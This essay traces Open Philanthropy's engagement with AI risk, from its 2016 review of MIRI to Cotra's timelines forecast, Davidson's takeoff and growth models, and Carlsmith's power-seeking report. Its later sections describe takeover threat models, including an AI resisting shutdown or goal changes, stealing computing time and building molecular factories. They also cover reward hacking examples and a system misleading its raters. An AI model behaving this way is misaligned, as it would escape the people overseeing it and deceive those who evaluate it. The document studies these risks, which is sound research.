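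This is Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument in machine learning terms. Bostrom had also made a similar division between accidents and misuse in 2003, when he distinguished makers who chose the wrong goal by mistake from makers who chose it on purpose. Karnofsky paid much more attention to misuse than MIRI did, and he considered misuse by authoritarian governments and terrorists as well as by the makers.

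He disagreed with MIRI mainly about how likely a catastrophe was. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions, though he could imagine changing his mind within a year. He expected AI to do more good than harm. He also thought that government regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and that exaggerated press coverage made such regulation more likely.

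He had also dropped his 2012 objection that early safety work would turn out to be irrelevant. A 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that objection, and conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that some work was worth doing whenever transformative AI came. He wanted leading researchers in AI and machine learning to do much of this work. He noted that the existing organisations had few people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research.

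### How the funder reviewed MIRI's research

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which was about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget and the largest grant MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of what it had found in the research.

Open Philanthropy described the review in unusual detail because donors had long found MIRI hard to assess. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. All were from the "Agent Foundations" agenda, MIRI's attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Four were about "logical uncertainty", which is doubt about something that already follows from mathematics, such as a distant digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory has no good way to express this doubt, because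 a perfect reasoner would give any value of the digit a probability of 0 or 1. A real reasoner who has not computed the digit should presumably give all ten values the same chance. The fifth result was about a computer system that must reason reliably about computations like its own. This is difficult for a system that works by proving theorems, because Gödel's results limit what it can prove about itself.

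The four technical advisors, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, divided up four of the papers so that two advisors reviewed each one in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were external reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

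They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-referential proofs. Its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made Karnofsky treat the cause as urgent.

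The external reviewers helped judge how much progress MIRI had made, but the conclusion that the agenda mattered little came from the advisors and staff. Open Philanthropy called that second conclusion "particularly tentative" and noted that some advisors thought versions of MIRI's approach could be valuable if pursued well.

Open Philanthropy still funded MIRI, partly because of MIRI's early work and influence. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money in recognition. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk. It valued MIRI's pessimism as a source of variety in a small field, and thought MIRI should receive something for the time its senior staff had spent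 on the review.

The funder credited MIRI with sharpening the alignment problem, but complained that it communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways." It said this had made mainstream researchers, including some of the people best placed to solve the problem, more dismissive of it or afraid of association with MIRI.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. Its executive director, Nate Soares, had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress, because the papers alone would not explain why the results mattered. This prediction is hard to evaluate because it fits good and bad research programmes equally well.

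Soares (2016) answered the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One external reviewer liked the general area and thought MIRI's researchers were clever, but that they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit established methods, because other people were less likely to answer them. Another reviewer found gaps in a proof, and MIRI published clarifications. Soares conceded that neither of the two papers on learning and logic was compelling alone. One gave a way to respect the logical relations between claims, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns in them. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, but combining the methods had led to logical induction, which he considered much more interesting.

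An advisor cited recent work on Q-learning, a popular way of training programs by reward, as an example of the research they would rather see. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had corrected this and improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that such work was useful but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

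Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. Compared with the advisors, he thought it would be much harder to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more likely that basic research could change which kind of transformative AI people built first. Both sides expected that, by default, people would not understand the reasoning of the first such systems. The advisors therefore wanted to work on the systems people were likely to build, while Soares wanted to change what people built.

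The dispute about tool AI came up again four years after Karnofsky's essay. One advisor doubted that the problem of self-reference would matter, and added that people might build tool AIs that weren't agents. Soares answered that the research would be about as valuable whether people used an AI as an agent or as a tool.

### Larger grants with the same doubts

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in detail after two years. Instead, in 2017, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. That was close to the sum it had refused in 2016, and it now aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

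Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Second, it had made more grants in the field since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

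On balance, the advisors' opinions still left the funder sceptical. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how much it differed from everything else. A foundation that expects most of its grants to fail and a few to succeed spectacularly can pay for such work without believing in it. The renewal is therefore evidence that one respected outsider had changed the funder's estimate of the odds, but much weaker evidence that the funder had adopted MIRI's approach.

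Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the grants, records a later grant of $2,652,500 over two years for general support. MIRI also received smaller grants, including $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety. The three general grants described here total about $6.9 million, less than half of what MIRI had received from the funder by July 2022.

FHI also became a grantee, and it received more than MIRI did in 2017 and 2018. By 2018 the funder was paying both institutes whose arguments it had spent years examining. The 2016 exchange is more useful than the institutes' later statements about the funder, partly because MIRI had just received a modest grant and a poor review, and so had little to lose by disagreeing.

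### The machine learning researchers

The advisors judged MIRI's agenda and also offered an alternative to it. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, using a cleaning robot as its main example. The problems include side effects the designer failed to rule out, programs that earn reward without doing the intended task, and systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training. Researchers could start on these problems with existing methods, which was not true of much of MIRI's agenda. On 24 June Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his post, and MIRI's announcement mentions the funder's interest in supporting work related to the paper.

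This put the advisors in an awkward position, since four people who had just published one research programme were reviewing another that was a candidate for money from the same source. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for papers mostly by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have worked on the older ones and could seem too close to MIRI. It describes no precaution against bias against MIRI. The professors' lukewarm reviews suggest that the advisors were not being unfair about the quality of the papers, but the reviews do not show how relevant the agenda was.

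The advisors on the 2016 grant had closer ties to MIRI than their disagreement suggests, and most of them had been hearing its case for years. Christiano had written a 2015 paper with MIRI's Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor about idealised agents that can reason about one another. Amodei had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, and he and Steinhardt both took part in the October 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy. Dewey had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI.

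Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that he might understand the problem better than the others, which made its staff less sure of their verdict. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, which might have inclined him to think well of it. Although he had the closest ties to the organization, he did not persuade Open Philanthropy to accept MIRI's agenda.

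Much of the evidence the advisors used to argue against MIRI's agenda came from outside MIRI, including results in image recognition and knowledge of what neural networks could and couldn't do. They applied this evidence to the question of how a capable system might go wrong while pursuing the goal it was given, which MIRI and Bostrom had been asking for a decade. In 2011, Amodei had doubted that the concept of friendly AI would apply to real systems. By 2016 he was helping to write a research agenda about accidents in real systems, so he had kept part of his objection while working on a version of the problem.

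Karnofsky worried that the funder's closest advisors and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber", so he requested 35 conversations with AI researchers he did not already know well. He had held 25 when he wrote the post. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but most of these researchers had not thought much about the risks, and several well-known people who he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations show that his views did not seem outlandish to the field, but they couldn't show that the views were right or that people outside the circle would have reached them unprompted.

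### Did power move away from MIRI?

Campos and Schiff see a larger change behind these events. In their account, power in the field began to move in 2015 and 2016 from a circle centred on MIRI to a group from effective altruism, represented by Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky. The new group was less pessimistic and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. It also expected AI to improve gradually, giving people time to learn from weaker systems before they had to control stronger ones. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's later disputes to this difference.

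Their evidence for the change in funding is good. They report that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. No organisation of that size could have competed with the funder in deciding which young researchers got salaries, but whether the funder pushed MIRI's views aside is a separate dispute.

Campos and Schiff have thinner evidence about beliefs. For the shift they cite Christiano's 2022 list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, written six years after it, and Karnofsky's 2012 essay, written three years before it, when Karnofsky had not yet accepted the cause. The essay shows that he rejected the idea of a sudden jump long before he had grants to give. But in his 2016 posts he left the question open, and thought that a few general breakthroughs might bring rapid progress on many tasks at once. Christiano may have expected gradual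 progress by then, and that view later became common in the group, but Karnofsky's posts do not commit the funder to it. Campos and Schiff themselves ask for historical research and interviews on the movement's social and intellectual history.

They also observe that some prominent members of MIRI's circle joined and led the newer organisations. Some of the people who replaced MIRI at the centre of the field had therefore learned the subject around MIRI, so a change of leadership doesn't reliably show where the ideas came from.

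## How new was the funder's work on AI timelines and takeoff?

Readers had to take much of Karnofsky's 2016 forecast on trust. Around 2019 Open Philanthropy started a Worldview Investigations team to examine and write up the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI. Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, joined the funder that year and later led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls an early meeting about the team's purpose. He and his colleagues wanted a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the funder's staff or advisors to be able to follow their reasoning about AI, and then either accept it or show where it went wrong. Their model was GiveWell's published analysis of malaria nets, which few donors read closely but anyone can spot-check.

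The team summed up the beliefs it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". "Soon" referred to timelines, "fast" to takeoff and "big" to the effect on economic growth. "Bad" referred to catastrophe, the subject of Carlsmith's later report on power-seeking AI. Karnofsky had argued for much of this in 2016, so the team was mostly checking and documenting beliefs that the funder was already acting on.

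The resulting reports express their authors' views. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2024 that its staff often disagreed about AI and that it had no "institutional view". Ajeya Cotra, an analyst there, wrote the main report on timelines. When she posted it on LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she warned that its conclusions did not yet reflect an institutional view.

### Measuring the brain

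The oldest way to forecast human-level AI is to estimate how much computing the brain does, then predict when a computer that powerful will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. Moravec estimated the computing needed to imitate the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10^14 operations a second. In his 1997 paper, Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. He calculated an upper bound by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10^17.

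Carlsmith (2020) returned to the question for the funder in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. The first multiplies up from the brain's parts, as Bostrom had done, and the second scales up from a part that computers can already imitate, as Moravec had done. The third sets a ceiling on the estimate using the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how little energy a computation can use. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's cells pass to one another.

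Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second plausible for matching the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Bostrom's range from 23 years earlier fits inside Carlsmith's, so the funder inherited this estimate almost unchanged. Carlsmith contributed the evidence for it, including published notes of his conversations with experts, and stated how likely he thought different values were.

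The middle figure comes from multiplying the brain's synapses, up to about 10^15, by about one firing a second and by the one to ten operations per firing in Carlsmith's central estimate. Bostrom's upper figure is higher mainly because he assumed 100 firings a second. Neurons may do complicated work internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so that work would have to take a great deal of computation per neuron to change the total much.

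Carlsmith says the report grew out of arguments suggested by Amodei, a machine learning researcher. The methods were already in print by then, and Carlsmith cites a 2008 study of brain emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom at FHI. He thanks Sandberg and Hanson for conversations, and Shulman, Beckstead and Muehlhauser for comments, but doesn't thank Yudkowsky. He also lists about two dozen people under neuroscience, most of them from outside the AI risk community, so much of the checking came from scientists with no stake in MIRI's arguments.

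### From running a brain to training one

By these estimates, powerful enough computers already existed in 2020. A graphics chip that sold for about $10,000 could perform 10^14 operations a second, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4×10^17. But nobody knew what program to run on them. Moravec and Kurzweil had both recognised this problem. Moravec argued that computing power set the pace of AI research, and Kurzweil spent a chapter on software.

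Training a machine learning model takes much more computing than running it afterwards. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Cotra centred her report on the cost of training, asking when a company could afford to train a single model that would be transformative if people ran copies of it everywhere.

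In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Cotra about where her report's approach came from. Cotra named Marvin Minsky and Kurzweil, and said that forecasters in their tradition tended to expect human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because they had underestimated the resources needed to find the right program. She believed her report was the first thorough public treatment of that problem, though she allowed that someone might have done it "very briefly in public before".

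Bostrom had already done part of this work. In *Superintelligence*, drawing on a 2012 paper he had written with Shulman, he estimated that computers would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in a year, which comes to between about 3×10^38 and 3×10^51 operations in total. Cotra's estimate for evolution, about 10^41, falls within this range. Bostrom had used the calculation to show that brute-force evolution would stay out of reach for a very long time, whereas Cotra made it one of six possible answers to how much computation training would take.

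She called these answers biological anchors. The smallest, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training a model takes as much computing as a human brain does by age thirty. That is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is about 10^24 operations. A thousand of Carlsmith's $10,000 chips, about $10 million worth, could do this in under four months at full speed.

Cotra doubted that anyone could build transformative AI very cheaply, because machine learning models had always needed more practice than people to learn the same task. She also reasoned that if it cost only a million dollars, somebody would almost certainly have built it by 2020. At $30 billion, she had no strong view on whether somebody would have. She therefore lowered the probability of costs between those two figures, with larger reductions for lower costs. Critics who expected AI within about five years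 told her that she overestimated how efficient markets are.

Her three middle anchors start from a neural network rather than a person's life. She assumed the network would need ten times as much computing to run as the brain does. The network could be somewhat less capable than a person, which would reduce the computing needed, but engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does. Her example is the camera, which is bulkier than an eye and sees less sharply. She then used published measurements of how the amount of training data grows with a network's size.

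The hard part was deciding what counts as one piece of data. A language model gets feedback after every word. A program learning the strategy game StarCraft might play for ten minutes before getting feedback on whether it won. An animal lives for years before natural selection acts on whether it reproduced. Cotra called the time before a learner gets feedback the effective horizon length. Short horizons gave a total of about 10^31 operations and long ones about 10^38. The effective horizon length has the best claim to being new of the ideas in her report, and she told Filan that nobody had studied it directly.

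The remaining anchor, between the lifetime and evolution anchors, assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave it little weight because nobody built models that way. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low. When she tried weighting every anchor equally as a check, her median barely changed, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a lot, and she acknowledged that the funder cared most about the early years.

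### A number from MIRI

To turn the number of operations needed into dates, Cotra also forecast the price of computing, company spending on it, and progress in algorithms, which reduces the computing needed for a given result. She projected that spending would grow from $1 billion in 2020 to about 1% of GDP, or roughly a trillion dollars, by 2050. If spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half years, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 would rise from 20% to 25%. She assumed that the price of computing would fall by another six orders of magnitude over 80 years, half as many as in the previous 75 years.

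She thought the estimate of algorithmic progress was the weakest of these. One of her two main sources for it came from MIRI. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) measured how much algorithms had improved in fields including chess, factoring and machine learning, and found gains 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. MIRI, where Katja Grace was a visiting researcher, said it had collected the data to help answer questions about the intelligence explosion.

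Cotra's other source was a 2020 study by OpenAI of how much less computing it took to match a 2012 result in image recognition. She relied on Christiano's summary of Grace's data, and she assumed slower progress than either source had measured because improvements on one narrow task might not carry over to a model that has to do many. Evidence gathered for MIRI's argument about a sudden takeoff therefore ended up in the funder's forecast of arrival dates, which is as direct an influence as any in the record. Cotra's report still depended on many of her own judgments. She said she had "basically nothing to go on" when she chose the points at which algorithmic progress would level off.

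Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and her 20% chance by 2036 was twice the minimum that Karnofsky had given in 2016. She told Filan that the funder had already been provisionally betting on a plausible case for AI within 10 to 20 years, and that 2036 mattered because it was the date in Karnofsky's post. If she had found no plausible path within 30 years, she would have expected the funder to change direction, for example by working with high school students and talking much less about AI. Her report could in principle have overturned the funder's belief, but it relied so heavily on judgment that her agreement with her employer is only modestly stronger evidence than the 2016 post.

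Tom Davidson, a colleague on the team, tried a method that needs no facts about brains. *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) starts from a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n+2) chance of success. Counting 64 failed years since the field's founding conference in 1956, it gives about a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036. Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule also gives the first year an even chance. He set a lower starting probability based on the record of other ambitious technologies, and his central estimate for 2036 was about 8%. The report took little from MIRI or FHI beyond the question of when advanced AI might arrive.

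The published work on timelines influenced the community that had supplied some of its parts. A LessWrong commenter called Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to climate scientists' models. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, called it the forecast he found most informative. Yudkowsky attacked its method in 2021. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) still described the report as the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, though its date of around 2050 no longer seemed plausible.

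### Yudkowsky's open problem

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, as it had in the past. Neither had a model for calculating which outcome was more likely.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. It quoted Sandberg's 2010 survey, which found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could happen. Yudkowsky said the central quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

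He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is greater than one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few of the neutrons are released late. If all of them had been released immediately, with the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small change in one quantity can therefore make the difference between a controllable process and an explosion.

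Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. With k below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which each improvement leads to a smaller one. In his example, an AI that invests an amount of work w gains log(w), so investing 1,000 gains about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the total gain to only about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up steadily. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

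With k well above 1, an AI improves itself before anyone can react. Yudkowsky imagined one that rewrites its own software, buys or steals time on other computers, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories. Part of his argument was that evolution had not taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder.

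He asked for formal curves so that people with different views could state which historical facts would prove them wrong. He also listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably could not know. The funder's team later did this formal work, but started with the question of the date.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Before Davidson's model, Christiano had restated the gradual view in a testable form. His 2018 post "Takeoff speeds" defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and that the mediocre one would already speed up the economy. Christiano had advised the funder since at least 2016, so the gradual view had a supporter close to the team.

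Davidson published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in 2023. Open Philanthropy summarises its question as how long AI will take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. Like Cotra, Davidson used an estimate of the computing needed to train AI that could do all of these tasks. He added a lower estimate for AI that could do 20% of them, then worked out how quickly developers would get from the lower figure to the higher one as spending grew, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. In his model, AI speeds up this progress by doing a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

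A simplified version of this feedback shows how it relates to Yudkowsky's k. Suppose AIs do all the research on algorithms. Let R be the total research done so far and A the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles r times whenever R doubles, then A = R^r. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so new research arrives in proportion to A, and dR/dt = R^r. Research then doubles at a steady rate if r is 1, while each doubling takes less time than the last if r is more than 1 and more time if r is less than 1.

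| Quantity in Davidson's model | Earlier version | Who had discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to train AI that can do all thinking tasks | Biological anchors | Cotra, and Bostrom for evolution |
| Extra computing between AI that can do 20% of tasks and 100% | How hard it was for evolution to get from early hominids to modern humans | Yudkowsky |
| Improvement in chips and algorithms from each doubling of research | Returns on cognitive reinvestment | Good informally, then Yudkowsky |
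| Share of the economy's thinking that AI does at each stage | Gradual replacement of human labour | Hanson |
| Years from 20% to 100% | Length of takeoff | Hanson and Yudkowsky, then Christiano |

The last column shows who had raised each idea before, but not necessarily where Davidson got it. He probably knew Yudkowsky's paper, since Open Philanthropy kept a copy on its website and Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when Yudkowsky wrote it, became a colleague of Davidson's. But economists such as Charles Jones had studied the returns to research for decades without any interest in AI risk, and had produced the kind of equation Davidson needed. He combined their mathematics with questions from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and a computing requirement from Cotra.

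Davidson, a researcher at the funder, estimated a median takeoff of about three years, with a 25% chance that it would last less than one. That is very fast by the standards of economic history, but closer to Christiano's view than to the sudden escape that Yudkowsky described. Davidson took up the earlier thinkers' question but did not adopt MIRI's answer.

### Explosive growth

If r is greater than 1, the same equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Economists had found this result before anyone applied it to AI. In 1993 Michael Kremer published a model of population since one million BC, in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after 250, so infinitely many doublings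 fit into 2,000 years. Kremer found that the model fit most of history well, but it failed in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children and extra wealth no longer led to a larger population.

Hanson had connected growth models to AI by 1998. Yudkowsky describes a paper in which Hanson assumed that computer owners could run copies of scanned human brains as skilled workers. People could then manufacture labour, and Hanson calculated that the economy would double every few months. In another paper, he divided economic history into periods of steady growth, each faster than the last, and predicted doubling times between a month and a year. Yudkowsky pointed out that these models include nobody smarter than an existing human. He distinguished a general economic speedup from Good's intelligence explosion, and called some models of the speedup "already well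 formalized".

"AI big" was therefore the belief with the most developed earlier work behind it, and that work came from academic economics and Hanson rather than MIRI. The funder commissioned two reports on it. One was David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman was not officially on the Worldview Investigations team, though Carlsmith says a similar impulse prompted the report. Roodman added randomness to a growth model like Kremer's and fitted it to estimates of world output over 12,000 years, which let him calculate how surprising each period was given what came before. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades. The fitted model's median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman didn't believe that output could become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the world economy might be less stable than its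 steady recent growth suggests.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asked how AI would change this pattern. If AI can replace workers in most jobs, richer societies can build more AI workers even when people have few children, and the feedback Kremer described starts again. Rich countries have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and, according to Open Philanthropy, Davidson found it plausible that the rate could be ten times higher by 2100.

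Davidson's argument is close to Hanson's from 1998, but Davidson gave much more space to reasons why it might be wrong. For example, some essential tasks might resist automation and hold back everything else, and the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI can supply researchers. He also published economists' reviews of the report and his exchanges with the sceptical reviewers.

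The research on growth also changed what the funder meant by transformative AI. Karnofsky's 2016 definition had been loose. Cotra told Filan that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She was still forecasting a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but her definition was specific enough for economists to dispute.

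## How new was the funder's case for AI takeover risk?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) took on "AI bad", the last part of the Worldview Investigations team's slogan. He examined what he called the "core argument" for fearing misaligned AI, which is that people may build machines that plan better than they do, fail to control what the machines aim at, and permanently lose power to them. He did not claim to have invented this argument, and wrote that he was mostly discussing the "classic issues" and that the basic idea had stayed much the same for years. He wanted to state it as a chain of premises and put a probability on each. His report is therefore a good test of whether formalizing an argument changes it.

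### Six premises and a multiplication

The chain concerns what Carlsmith called APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to predict roughly what would happen if the system gained or lost power over people. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it isn't strategically aware.

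Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** people can build APS systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentive:** there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| **Difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
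| **Damage:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, which matches the arithmetic. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases that break one of the premises, such as a dangerous system someone builds out of scientific curiosity. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

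The two 40% figures lower the overall estimate most. For the difficulty premise, Carlsmith distinguished full alignment from practical alignment. He thought it would be very hard to build a fully aligned system, which would not misbehave on any input that physics allows. A practically aligned system only has to behave on the inputs it actually receives, and its makers can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train it not to seek power in ways they can see. Carlsmith found the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge.

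On the disempowerment premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. He expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react, just as accidents at nuclear power stations had led countries such as the United States to build fewer stations.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. In a later essay, he explained that people with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that one of their probabilities will double. His own estimate had doubled in 13 months. This supports his warning that the first figure was "highly-unstable", though it doesn't prove that he had made a mistake. When he left the funder in November 2025, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying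 humanity's future.

### Where the premises came from

Carlsmith based the feasibility figure mainly on the funder's own research, including Cotra's forecast, which put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. That premise therefore has the same mixed origins as the timelines work.

The incentive premise continues the argument about tools and agents. Carlsmith cited Karnofsky's 2012 essay and replied, citing Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen, that even a program that only makes predictions may do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Branwen had also used Karnofsky's example of Google Maps against the case for tools, arguing that drivers want to be at their destination more than they want good advice about a route.

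Nine years after the essay, Carlsmith, an analyst at Karnofsky's own organisation, gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build agents. Companies now sell agents, which suggests that his estimate was not too high. Some of his reasons for doubt also came from FHI. He drew on an unpublished list by FHI researcher Ben Garfinkel and on Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that many specialised AI services could do the work of one general agent.

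The difficulty and damage premises depend on an older claim that power is useful for almost any goal. A system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own existence. It also has reasons to stop people from changing its goal, improve its own reasoning, develop better technology and gather resources. Carlsmith credited this list to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which followed Omohundro, and he also cited Yudkowsky.

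Carlsmith stated the claim more narrowly than they had. He said that if an APS system sometimes makes plans to pursue a bad objective, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. His example was an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of them. This could do a lot of harm, but it threatens nothing larger unless the AI also hacks into other computers or resists removal. He called the claim empirical and allowed that training might produce systems that never consider such plans.

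He also considered the objection that most people don't seem hungry for power, and replied that how much they seek it depends on how easy it is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. His evidence from real AI was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of programs played hide and seek. The researchers rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to seize blocks and ramps. The experiment is weak evidence about dangerous systems, because nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

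MIRI had already put this claim in a stricter, mathematical form. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and MIRI's Nate Soares published in 2015, and another that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It sets out five challenges that many such theorems face. Carlsmith cited Turner's work but made his own case in ordinary language, without relying on the idea that an AI maximises a mathematical measure of value. If these models fail, his argument loses some support but is not refuted.

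The difficulty premise also draws on the problem of giving a machine the right goal, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about by 2003. Carlsmith restated it for machine learning. Developers usually train a system on a proxy, a measure that is correlated with what they want but not identical to it. In one experiment, a program rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to look as if it was grasping. A system that knows more than the people rating it could earn high ratings by misleading them.

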